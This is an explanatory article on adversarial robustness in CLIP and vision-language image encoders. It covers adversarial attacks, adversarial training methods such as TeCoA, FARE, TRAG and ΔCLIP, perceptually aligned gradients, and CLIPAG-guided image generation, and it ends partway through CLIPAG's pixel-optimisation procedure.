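# Perceptual alignment in adversarially robust CLIP and vision-language encoders

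## CLIP, adversarial attacks and the gradients of robust classifiers

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in 2021. One network takes an image, the other takes text, and each outputs a vector, a long list of numbers. OpenAI trained the two together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. Because CLIP makes it possible to compare images directly with text, it became a standard part of other systems. Text-to-image tools use it to score how well an image fits a prompt, and many language models that accept images use CLIP's image network to convert them into vectors.

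An attacker can completely change the output of CLIP, or of an ordinary image classifier, by altering a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Training image classifiers to withstand such attacks had an unintended side effect. Their gradients with respect to the input pixels make sense to people, and can even be used to turn noise into a recognisable picture. Since 2023, several groups have tested whether the same training gives CLIP these properties.

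### How CLIP learns and classifies

For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image–text pairs from the web, using 500,000 search queries to cover as many visual concepts as possible. They first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned slowly because people write all sorts of text next to a picture, so they switched to the easier task of predicting only which text goes with which image.

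CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text. An encoder is a network that turns an input into a vector, called its embedding. CLIP compares an image with a text by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings. This cosine similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A training batch of N image-caption pairs allows N × N combinations, of which only N are real. The loss falls when each image is closer to its own caption than to the other N − 1 captions, and when each caption is closer to its own image than to the other images. Radford and colleagues set N to 32,768, so each image was compared with 32,767 wrong captions.

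Cosines span too narrow a range to give confident probabilities. CLIP therefore multiplies them by a learned number, the logit scale, which the team capped at 100 to keep training stable. A softmax then raises e to the power of each scaled score and divides each result by their total, so the probabilities add up to 1.

CLIP can use the same method to classify images into categories it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per category, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and CLIP picks the sentence whose embedding is closest to the image's. Suppose a photograph has a cosine of 0.30 with the sentence about a dog and 0.25 with the one about a cat. At a logit scale of 100, the scores are 30 and 25. The dog is then e^5, or about 148, times as probable as the cat, so a cosine difference of 0.05 is enough to give the dog a probability of roughly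 99% and the cat 1%.

The best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. That matched the original ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet examples, none of which CLIP used. But Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at some specialised tasks, such as counting objects and classifying satellite images.

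### Why tiny changes are enough

The input gradient of a score measures how fast the score changes as each pixel value rises. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each value. The gradient can be displayed as a picture, and much of what follows depends on what that picture looks like.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses to make the model fail. The perturbation budget, ε, limits its size, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each value. At ε = 4/255, every value may move by up to four of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. An ℓ2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker may spread over many values or concentrate in a few. The two kinds of budget are not numerically comparable, since moving every value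 of a 224×224 RGB image by 4/255 produces a change of ℓ2 length about 6.1.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simple account of why small budgets do so much damage. For small changes, a network's score behaves almost like a weighted sum of the pixel changes, with the gradient's entries as weights. The best move under an ℓ∞ budget is then to shift every pixel value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. To first order, the score moves by

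ε × (sum of the absolute values of the gradient).

The sum grows with the number of pixels, while ε stays as small as before.

In the dog and cat example, we assume that the gradient of the gap between the two cosines has entries averaging 0.0001 in absolute value, a figure chosen for illustration. With 150,528 entries and ε = 4/255, the attack changes the gap by about 0.24, while the original gap was only 0.05. On this estimate, changing each pixel value by less than 1/255 would be enough to make the two cosines equal. Random noise of strength 4/255 has almost no effect because its contributions for and against the dog mostly cancel. If all the gradient entries had the same size, the noise would typically change the gap by about 0.0006.

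The estimate is rough, since networks are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found significantly more non-linearity along the attack direction than along random ones, which the paper presents as a refutation of the linear account. The arithmetic still explains why many tiny changes can add up, but it cannot predict how much a real network's score will change.

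In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested a large CLIP model on 13 zero-shot datasets. Its average accuracy was 73.1% on unchanged images (clean accuracy) and 0.0% when an attacker could alter each image within an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 (robust accuracy).

### Training on the worst case

Goodfellow and colleagues' attack takes a single step, while projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, takes many. PGD starts from the image or a random point near it. At each step, it computes the gradient, moves a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, and, if the result exceeds the budget, projects it back to the nearest permitted image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this projection clips each pixel value to within ε of the original.

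Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the inner half of a training method. Where ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over images x with labels y, adversarial training solves

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The attacker maximizes the loss by perturbing the images, and the trainer minimizes that maximum by adjusting the network's weights. Each training step runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights on the perturbed images. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around single images, the losses it reached clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. Their network for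 CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried.

Robustness lowers clean accuracy, and Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) show one reason why with a toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Each input has one feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others that are each only weakly correlated with it. An ordinary classifier averages the weak features and gets more than 99% of cases right, but an attacker can flip that average by shifting every weak feature slightly towards the wrong label. They proved that in this setting any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. A robust classifier has to rely on the one strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%.

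### Gradients that people can read

The toy problem also suggests a possible benefit of robustness. People do not react to perturbations this small either, so a network that must ignore them may end up using features closer to the ones people use. To look for signs of this, Tsipras and colleagues displayed input gradients as images, only clipping and rescaling them. The gradients of ordinary networks looked like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks traced edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers also used gradients to change images by much more than the perturbation budgets used in training allowed. With robust networks, the images came to resemble another class, while with ordinary networks they only became noisier. The researchers called these experiments "only exploratory".

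In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) applied this observation to image synthesis. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3. To generate an image of a given class, they drew a blurry starting image from a normal distribution fitted to that class, then took 60 gradient steps to raise the class score while staying within an ℓ2 distance of 40. This produced recognisable animals and objects without a generative model. They used the same procedure to fill in missing regions of images and to turn horses into zebras.

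The image-quality scores need careful interpretation because they conflict. The method scored 259 on the Inception Score, which rewards images that another classifier labels confidently, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator. But it did much worse on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues gave the likely reason: their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other classifiers too. The robust network was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, so readable gradients do not require an especially good classifier. They do depend on what the classifier has learned. For example, one robust horse-and-zebra classifier had apparently associated "horse" with blue sky, and its image translations failed.

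An image can also be approximately recovered from a robust network's features. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took two unrelated photographs and altered the first until its vector in the network's second-to-last layer matched that of the second, the target. With an ordinary network this was easy, and the altered photograph still looked like the original despite having almost the same vector as the target. With a robust network, a close match required a large change to the pixels, and the altered photograph came to look like the target, even when the target's class was absent from the training data.

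These three results came from an overlapping group of researchers at MIT and relied on adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, instead used randomized smoothing, which makes a network more robust by averaging its output over many copies of the image with random noise added. Following the smoothed network's gradients also produced pictures of the target class. With more noise, the pictures tended to show a single object rather than scattered fragments of it, but they often lacked overall coherence; for example, one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Readable gradients also seem to promote robustness. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have such gradients and found that the classifiers became significantly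 more robust.

Kaur and colleagues coined the term "perceptually aligned gradients" for input gradients whose pattern looks to people like the thing the model is scoring, such as a dog when the score is for "dog". Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, point out that researchers use the term loosely. Some use it to mean that a single gradient highlights the relevant parts of an image, and others to mean that following the gradient over many steps produces a new image. A model could do well by one definition and poorly by the other.

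Srinivas and colleagues also offer the leading explanation, off-manifold robustness. Natural images occupy a thin sheet, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel patterns, and a classifier needs to be sensitive only to changes along this manifold that affect the class. Robust training suppresses sensitivity in every direction, but the classifier must stay sensitive in the useful directions to classify real images accurately. The remaining gradient therefore points towards changes that produce another plausible image.

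They tested this by comparing classifier gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator whose gradients indicate how to make an image more probable. The resemblance grew with robustness, peaked, and then fell as excessive robustness also destroyed accuracy. This supports their account, although they did not prove that robust training must produce the effect. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) fits the account less well. It compared the main directions of variation in natural images with those in the inputs that networks assign to a class, and found that even the most robust networks overlap with natural images only slightly more than chance. The two findings can both hold, because this comparison is global and Srinivas and colleagues' theory concerns gradients at individual images. Still, the newer result suggests that robust training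 moves a network only a little way towards the structure of natural images.

Most of this evidence is also too weak to justify the word "perceptual." *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) noted that claims of human alignment in robust vision models rested mostly on visualizations rather than on studies with human subjects. Visualizations are still common evidence. For instance, *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) shows gradients of robust face-recognition models that trace eyes, noses and mouths. Studies with human subjects now exist, and in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), robust classifiers agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

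### Why CLIP is a harder test

The classifiers in these early experiments had a fixed list of classes, and adversarial training covered all of them. CLIP can score an image against any sentence, so to count as perceptually aligned, its gradients should look right for "a cartoon of a sad robot" as well as for "dog", even if the sentence played no part in the robust training. The early results also came mainly from convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, whereas the most widely used CLIP models have a Vision Transformer, which cuts the image into square patches. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023), the first study of aligned gradients in a vision-language model, found that an ordinary CLIP of this type had gradients with a strong blocky pattern and no visible relation to the text.

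Most researchers also lack the compute to train a robust CLIP from scratch. The largest Vision Transformer that Radford and colleagues trained took 12 days on 256 GPUs, and running ten PGD steps before each update would multiply that compute roughly tenfold. The practical alternative is to briefly fine-tune a trained CLIP on adversarial images, which Schlarmann and colleagues did with about 0.2% of the original training compute.

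Fine-tuning risks what Ganz and Elad call catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities the network learned in its original training. Ordinary CLIP is so easy to attack that making it robust may require large changes to its weights, and the fine-tuning data are far less varied than the 400 million pairs it was first trained on. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) also argues that adversarial training must be adapted for CLIP to prevent this forgetting. In Schlarmann and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning at a budget of 2/255 cut average clean accuracy on the 13 zero-shot datasets from 73.1% to 60.0% with the TeCoA method and to 67.0% with their own method, FARE.

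## Two ways to train a robust CLIP image encoder (TeCoA and FARE)

TeCoA and FARE both start from a finished CLIP model. They leave the text encoder unchanged and fine-tune only the image encoder, using adversarial training on ImageNet photographs. They differ in the loss. TeCoA's loss measures how well the attacked image still matches its class name. FARE's measures how far the attack has moved the image's embedding. (CLIPAG, the subject of the next section, trains on captioned images instead.)

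### TeCoA: keep the right class name closest

The standard way to train a robust classifier is to compare its output with a class number, without using CLIP's text encoder. Xu and Sun (2025), in *Navigating the Trade-off*, a review of defences for CLIP, blame this mismatch for the collapse in accuracy on other datasets after standard adversarial training of CLIP. Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, kept the text in the loss by training CLIP's own zero-shot classifier, a method they call TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training).

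The text encoder first turns the 1,000 ImageNet class names, each in its prompt, into 1,000 fixed vectors t₁ to t₁₀₀₀. For an image x with label y, the loss is

L_TeCoA = max over z, with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, of −log [ e^(s·cos(φ(z), t_y)) / Σₖ e^(s·cos(φ(z), tₖ)) ].

Here φ is the image encoder, z is the attacked image and s is CLIP's logit scale. The fraction is the probability the zero-shot classifier assigns the correct class, so the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy at the permitted image that makes it largest.

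In Schlarmann and colleagues' version, each training step uses 128 labelled images. PGD attacks the images over ten iterations with a step size of 1/255, and the optimizer then adjusts the image encoder's weights to lower the loss on the attacked images.

The dog photograph from the previous section has cosines of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.25 to "cat". With a logit scale of 100 and only these two classes, the loss on the clean image would be about 0.007. If PGD changes the cosines to 0.26 and 0.29, the probability of "dog" falls to 4.7% and the loss rises to 3.05. The weight update then moves the attacked photograph's embedding towards "dog" and away from "cat".

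Mao and colleagues reported that robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. They also tried visual prompt tuning, which keeps the encoder's weights fixed and learns a small addition to its input. Fine-tuning the weights worked better than prompt tuning when the loss contained text, and worse when it didn't.

### FARE: keep the embedding where it was

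FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings), by Schlarmann and colleagues, uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original image encoder, φ_orig, and minimises

L_FARE = max over z, with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε, of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖₂².

At each training step, the frozen copy embeds the clean image to produce a target vector. PGD then searches for the permitted perturbation that moves the new encoder's embedding as far as possible from this target, and the weight update reduces that distance. The two encoders are identical when training begins, so on a clean image both the distance and its gradient are zero. The attack must therefore start from a slightly perturbed image.

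The clean image is one of the permitted choices of z, so its distance from the target can't exceed the worst-case distance. Reducing the worst-case distance therefore also limits how far the embeddings of clean images can drift, and the loss doesn't need a separate term for them.

A Vision Transformer outputs one vector for each image patch and another, the class token, for the whole image. Schlarmann and colleagues applied the loss only to the class token, because including the patch vectors took more memory and compute without improving the results. Summing absolute differences instead of squared ones in the loss gave almost the same accuracy.

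### What each method preserves

TeCoA's loss depends only on the cosines between an image and 1,000 class names. Schlarmann and colleagues point out two consequences. First, nothing in the loss preserves the match between images and other texts. For example, ImageNet has only a few classes for cars, while Stanford Cars labels each car's exact model, and TeCoA can blur the differences between car models without increasing its loss. Second, cosines don't depend on the length of a vector, so fine-tuning can stretch or shrink embeddings arbitrarily. This is harmless in zero-shot classification but not in language models that take in the raw embedding. Developers could fix the second problem by retraining the layers that connect the encoder to the language model, but the first has no easy fix.

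FARE ties down the whole vector, both direction and length. The original text encoder should therefore still fit, and so should any other system built on CLIP's image embeddings. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that for every text t,

|cos(φ(x), t) − cos(φ_orig(x), t)| ≤ 2 · ‖φ(x) − φ_orig(x)‖ / max(‖φ(x)‖, ‖φ_orig(x)‖),

where t stands for the text's embedding. The proof is short. A cosine is a dot product with a vector of length 1, so it cannot change by more than the distance between the two image embeddings after both are scaled to length 1. The factor of 2 allows for that scaling.

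The theorem explains why FARE should work, but it is too loose to guarantee much about real models. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, measured the distance between the original and fine-tuned encoders' embeddings, scaled to length 1, on clean images from 15 datasets. For FARE the average squared distance was 0.161, or a distance of about 0.4. At that distance, the theorem allows a cosine to change by as much as 0.4, while a difference of 0.05 is enough to decide between "dog" and "cat". FARE's good accuracy on new classes is therefore known from experiments and does not follow from the theorem. Presumably most of the drift changes the cosines for competing class names by similar amounts.

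TeCoA moves embeddings much further from the original CLIP's than FARE does. Cui and colleagues' measurements give an average cosine between an image's original and fine-tuned embeddings of 0.92 for FARE and 0.78 for TeCoA. Schlarmann and colleagues found a wider gap using mean squared distance, which also counts changes in length. On ImageNet images, this distance was 32.7 for a FARE encoder and 236.9 for a TeCoA encoder, both trained at ε = 2/255. An attack at 4/255 raised these figures to 103.9 and 301.9, so most of TeCoA's displacement is present without an attack. For the original CLIP, the distance under attack was 903.8.

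Because FARE needs only an image encoder and some images, it also works for models without a text encoder. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used it to make robust versions of DINO and DINOv2, image encoders trained on pictures without captions. TeCoA could not be applied directly, since DINO has no text encoder to embed the class names. FARE depends on the quality of the original embeddings because it also reproduces their flaws.

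Croce and colleagues call the robust CLIP models R-CLIP-T when they come from TeCoA and R-CLIP-F when they come from FARE.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's ViT-L/14, a large Vision Transformer with patches 14 pixels wide. Croce and colleagues, an overlapping team, applied the same recipe to three smaller encoders pretrained on LAION-2B, a public dataset of captioned web images. Two are Vision Transformers, with patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, and the third, ConvNeXt-B, is a convolutional network. Both teams fine-tuned each robust model for two passes through ImageNet, with ten PGD steps per update.

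Both teams tested accuracy on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using two strong variants of PGD from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. The table shows the percentage of images classified correctly.

| Image encoder | Fine-tuning | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 13 datasets, clean | 13 datasets, 2/255 | 13 datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | none | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
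| | TeCoA, ε = 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| | FARE, ε = 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| | TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| | FARE, ε = 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | none | 66.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 58.3 | 41.5 | 25.8 | 46.8 | 34.5 | 23.3 |
| | FARE, ε = 4/255 | 55.4 | 32.6 | 16.3 | 53.8 | 35.5 | 21.2 |
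| ViT-B/16 | none | 70.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 64.0 | 47.9 | 31.9 | 51.5 | 38.4 | 26.4 |
| | FARE, ε = 4/255 | 61.2 | 38.9 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 39.2 | 23.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 71.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | TeCoA, ε = 4/255 | 67.1 | 51.7 | 35.3 | 56.2 | 44.1 | 31.8 |
| | FARE, ε = 4/255 | 62.6 | 42.3 | 23.4 | 60.2 | 44.1 | 28.4 |

TeCoA beats FARE in every ImageNet comparison, and with ViT-L/14 it also beats the original CLIP on clean images. But TeCoA's loss used the ImageNet labels, so ImageNet is no longer a zero-shot test for it. The other 13 datasets are a better measure of what the encoder has kept from the original CLIP.

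On those datasets, FARE has higher clean accuracy than TeCoA for every architecture, by 4 to 7 points. The gap is widest on datasets with similar classes. On Stanford Cars, the original ViT-L/14 scored 77.9%, compared with 70.5% after FARE at 2/255 and 50.1% after TeCoA. But FARE, like TeCoA, trains only on ImageNet photographs, and it did not prevent a large drop in accuracy on images that look very different from them. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to about 25% with either method.

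The methods differ less clearly in robust accuracy on the 13 datasets. Schlarmann and colleagues present FARE as slightly more robust at 4/255, with 32.4% to TeCoA's 31.9%. That lead comes from PCAM, a two-class medical dataset on which FARE scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, which is what a classifier would get by giving nearly the same answer every time. Without PCAM, the averages are 31.0% and 30.9%. On all three of Croce and colleagues' encoders, TeCoA was 2 to 3 points more robust at 4/255. At 2/255, FARE was level or slightly ahead on those encoders, and almost 4 points ahead on ViT-L/14.

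The training budget matters as much as the choice of method. Raising it from 2/255 to 4/255 lowered FARE's clean accuracy on the 13 datasets by 5.9 points and raised its accuracy against attacks at 4/255 by 11.9 points. Raising the learning rate involves a similar trade-off. In trials with FARE on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a tenfold higher rate improved robust accuracy on ImageNet at 2/255 from 29.6% to 34.2% but lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%, so Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate.

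The FARE paper also had to show that its comparison with TeCoA was fair. Mao and colleagues had trained TeCoA on a ViT-B/32 for ten epochs with two PGD steps at a budget of 1/255. Retraining it with FARE's settings, at about the same compute, raised its clean accuracy from 54.6% to 70.3% on ImageNet and from 50.3% to 53.1% on the other datasets. FARE reached 60.5% on those other datasets, so it still had higher clean accuracy there than the stronger baseline. TeCoA remained more robust to attacks beyond the training budget, with 26.6% robust accuracy at 2/255 compared with FARE's 20.1%.

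Both methods trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy in zero-shot classification. This trade-off may be specific to the task, because Croce and colleagues did not find it when they used the same encoders to judge how similar two images look.

### Stronger encoders since 2024

Several later methods combine TeCoA's supervision with a way to keep the model close to the original CLIP. PMG-AFT penalizes the new model when its class probabilities differ from the original's, and AGFT replaces the hard labels with the original model's own probabilities. Cui and colleagues compared seven methods, including their own, TRAG, on ImageNet and 15 other datasets at a budget of 2/255. With ViT-L/14, average clean and robust accuracy were 64.1% and 40.0% for TeCoA, 69.1% and 45.0% for FARE, and 70.8% and 49.5% for TRAG. These averages are not comparable with those in the table above, because they include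 ImageNet, cover different datasets and come from a shorter attack.

TRAG adds a drift penalty to TeCoA's loss. FARE penalises a shift of a given size equally in all directions, whether or not it changes how well the image fits any text. Cui and colleagues wanted to penalise harmful directions more, so they calculated how the text encoder's output responds to small changes in the word vectors of each ImageNet class name. TRAG penalises drift more in the directions where this response is strong, and gives most weight to the class names that the original CLIP scores as a good match for the image.

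TRAG's embeddings moved further from the originals than FARE's, but under attack TRAG retained 46.3% of the original CLIP's correct predictions, compared with 39.7% for FARE and 34.5% for TeCoA. Closeness to the original embedding therefore seems to be only a rough proxy for how well its meaning is preserved.

Most of TRAG's gain over FARE seems to come from using the two kinds of loss together, though. In a test with ViT-B/32, Cui and colleagues replaced their weighted penalty with an unweighted one like FARE's and kept the rest of the training the same. This simpler combination scored 58.7% clean and 34.4% robust, compared with 57.1% and 29.3% for FARE alone and 59.6% and 35.1% for the full method. On two consumer graphics cards, training took only three hours for FARE and about four for TeCoA and TRAG.

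Other researchers have trained with richer text, but this does not by itself make up for the small scale of fine-tuning. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) argues that TeCoA overfits to its class-name templates, and uses detailed captions to steer the attack during training. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tunes on captioned web images. In Cui and colleagues' classification tests, the first method came within about a point of FARE on both clean and robust accuracy with ViT-B/32. The second fell slightly behind FARE on both when all the methods trained on the same three million captioned images.

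Adversarial training from the start has produced a much larger improvement. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained ΔCLIP on DataComp-1B, a web collection of roughly a billion image–text pairs. They trained the text encoder on clean data first, then froze it while training the image encoder on attacked images. To save compute, they began with 112×112-pixel images and two PGD steps, and ended with 336×336-pixel images and four steps.

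ΔCLIP reached 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy at 4/255 on ImageNet, without fine-tuning on ImageNet. In the same test at 4/255, the ViT-L/14 encoders fine-tuned at that budget scored 42.5% with TeCoA and 35.4% with FARE. On Stanford Cars, Wang and colleagues report that ΔCLIP's robust accuracy was about 70 points higher than that of either encoder.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of adversarial pre-training, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network that takes larger images and learned from more data. Its clean accuracy is also uneven. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary classifiers tend to get wrong, it scored 46.1%, while OpenAI's CLIP at the same image size scored 77.5%. Robust training may not be the cause of this gap, since an ordinary CLIP trained on LAION-400M, another web collection, scored 46.5%.

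## Generating images from text with a robust CLIP (CLIPAG)

In 2023, Ganz and Elad fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial images to get gradients they could follow to turn a sentence into a picture, whereas TeCoA and FARE aim for accuracy under attack. They called the model CLIPAG, short for CLIP with perceptually aligned gradients.

### Training on captions

CLIPAG's loss uses whole captions in place of TeCoA's 1,000 class names. For an image x whose caption has the embedding t, the loss is

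L_CLIPAG = max over δ, with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1.5, of [ 1 − cos(φ(x + δ), t) ].

PGD takes five steps to push the image's embedding away from its caption's, and the weight update then moves the attacked image's embedding back toward the caption's. The formula shows a single pair, but Ganz and Elad trained on batches, as in CLIP's original training. The loss does not use the original image encoder, so the frozen text encoder is the only link between the new model and the old one. Freezing it also reduced the computation needed for training.

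CLIPAG starts from a ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-2B. The training data were captioned web images from SBU, CC3M, CC12M and a 4% sample of LAION-400M (about 16 million pairs). Training accumulated gradients over ten smaller batches before each update, for an effective batch size of 40,960 on eight GPUs.

The ℓ2 budget of 1.5 is small. An attacker who spreads the change evenly over an image's 150,528 values can move each one by 1.5/√150,528, or 0.0039, about 1/255. The attacker could instead use the budget to change just two values from 0 to 1. Santurkar and colleagues trained their image-generating classifier with an ℓ2 budget of 3, and the 4/255 versions of TeCoA and FARE were trained on changes with an ℓ2 length of up to 6.1.

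Ganz and Elad kept the perturbation budget small because a larger one would have forced larger changes to the weights and caused more forgetting, and because earlier work had found readable gradients in classifiers trained with small budgets. They published no zero-shot accuracy for CLIPAG on clean or attacked images, so it is unclear how robust the model is or how much of CLIP's general ability it kept.

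### What the gradients look like

The gradient comparison covered ordinary CLIP, the same CLIP with randomized smoothing, and CLIPAG. For each model, the gradient of the cosine similarity between an image and its paired text was displayed as a picture. The images were ImageNet photographs and some cartoons. Ordinary CLIP gave the blocky pattern described earlier. Smoothing with random noise reduced the blockiness and brought out some structure related to the text. CLIPAG's gradients matched the text best.

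That ranking is a judgment by eye from a handful of images. Ganz and Elad did not score the alignment or show the gradients to a panel of viewers. They also had no control model fine-tuned on the same captions without attacks, so the comparison can't separate the effects of adversarial training and extra training. The smoothing result helps a little, because smoothing moved the gradients in the same direction without extra training.

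A second demonstration used GradCAM, which multiplies a network layer's features by their gradients to make a heatmap of the image regions that affect a score. For a dog, a parrot, some cars and a monkey, CLIPAG's heatmaps covered the named object better than ordinary CLIP's did. They also changed much less under an attack that lowered the image's similarity to a phrase such as "a cat" and raised its similarity to "not a cat". The attack had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which permits changes with about eight times the Euclidean length of those in CLIPAG's training. The evidence is again visual, and ordinary CLIP's poor heatmaps may partly reflect the method, because GradCAM was designed for convolutional networks and works less well on Vision Transformers.

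Most of the CLIPAG paper, though, is about following the gradient over many steps to make a new image.

### CLIPAG inside existing image tools

Two years earlier, *CLIPDraw* (Frans, Soros and Witkowski, 2021) had used ordinary CLIP to make drawings. Its program scatters random curves on a white canvas, each with a few control points, a thickness and a colour. It renders the curves as an image, computes the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and the prompt's, and passes the gradient back through the renderer to adjust the curves. At each step it scores several copies of the drawing, called augmented views, each with a random crop and perspective shift. Without these views, the program produced high-scoring drawings that people could not make sense of.

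*CLIPDraw* presents the views as a way to keep a drawing recognisable under distortion. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) explains that CLIP's gradient for a single image is quite noisy, and that averaging over many altered copies makes each update more reliable. If part of the gradient varies randomly and independently between views, averaging over eight views shrinks that part by a factor of √8, or about 2.8, while a part that all the views share, such as the outline of a dog, keeps its full size.

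If CLIPAG's gradients are better to begin with, it should need augmented views less. Ganz and Elad replaced ordinary CLIP with CLIPAG in CLIPDraw and generated drawings for 100 prompts written by ChatGPT, with and without augmented views. Two other CLIP models, a ConvNeXt and a ViT-H/14, each matched every drawing to the closest of the 100 prompts, so chance accuracy is 1%. A separate model, trained on human ratings of more than 250,000 images, predicted how attractive each drawing was on a scale from 1 to 10. In the table, "preferred" is the share of prompts for which a drawing got the higher predicted rating of its pair. Cosines are multiplied by 100.

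| Model guiding CLIPDraw | Augmented views | Aesthetic score | Preferred | Cosine, ConvNeXt | Prompt found, ConvNeXt | Cosine, ViT-H/14 | Prompt found, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | 3.70 | 22% | 27.1 | 2% | 18.1 | 1% |
| CLIPAG | no | 3.98 | 78% | 32.1 | 19% | 26.3 | 32% |
| CLIP | yes | 4.14 | 34% | 35.4 | 31% | 31.6 | 70% |
| CLIPAG | yes | 4.31 | 66% | 36.0 | 52% | 32.0 | 72% |

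Without augmented views, the judges matched ordinary CLIP's drawings to the right prompts no more often than chance. They did clearly better on CLIPAG's drawings but still missed most of them. With augmented views, the result depends on the judge. The ConvNeXt matched 21 more of CLIPAG's drawings than of CLIP's, while the ViT-H/14 matched only two more, a difference that could easily be chance.

The evidence from the other two tools is weaker. VQGAN+CLIP adjusts the input of a pretrained image generator, VQGAN, until the output matches a text. On 100 captions from MS-COCO, a dataset of photographs with human-written captions, replacing CLIP with CLIPAG raised the average cosine similarity, measured with a ViT-H/14, from 33.4 to 34.3. CLIPStyler repaints a photograph in a style given as text, such as "Cubism" or "Green Crystal", and normally trains a small network for each photograph. Ganz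 and Elad show examples in which ordinary CLIP fails without that network while CLIPAG still produces a usable result, but they do not measure the difference.

### From coloured blobs to a picture

Curves and pretrained generators both restrict what an optimiser can draw. Ganz and Elad's main experiment drops these restrictions and changes the pixels directly:

1. Shrink the images of Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, to 16 by 16 pixels and fit a Gaussian mixture model to them, with one Gaussian per class. Draw several random samples from each Gaussian. They look like coloured blobs.
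2. Enlarge the samples to 224 by 224 pixels and keep the one whose embedding has the highest cosine with the prompt's.
3. Copy this image several times and apply random crops and other random changes to each copy.
4. Embed the copies with CLIPAG and compute their cosine similarities with the prompt.
5. Compute the gradient of the combined similarity with respect to the pixels of the original image, and update the pixels to raise it.
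6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the image has had 1,000 updates.

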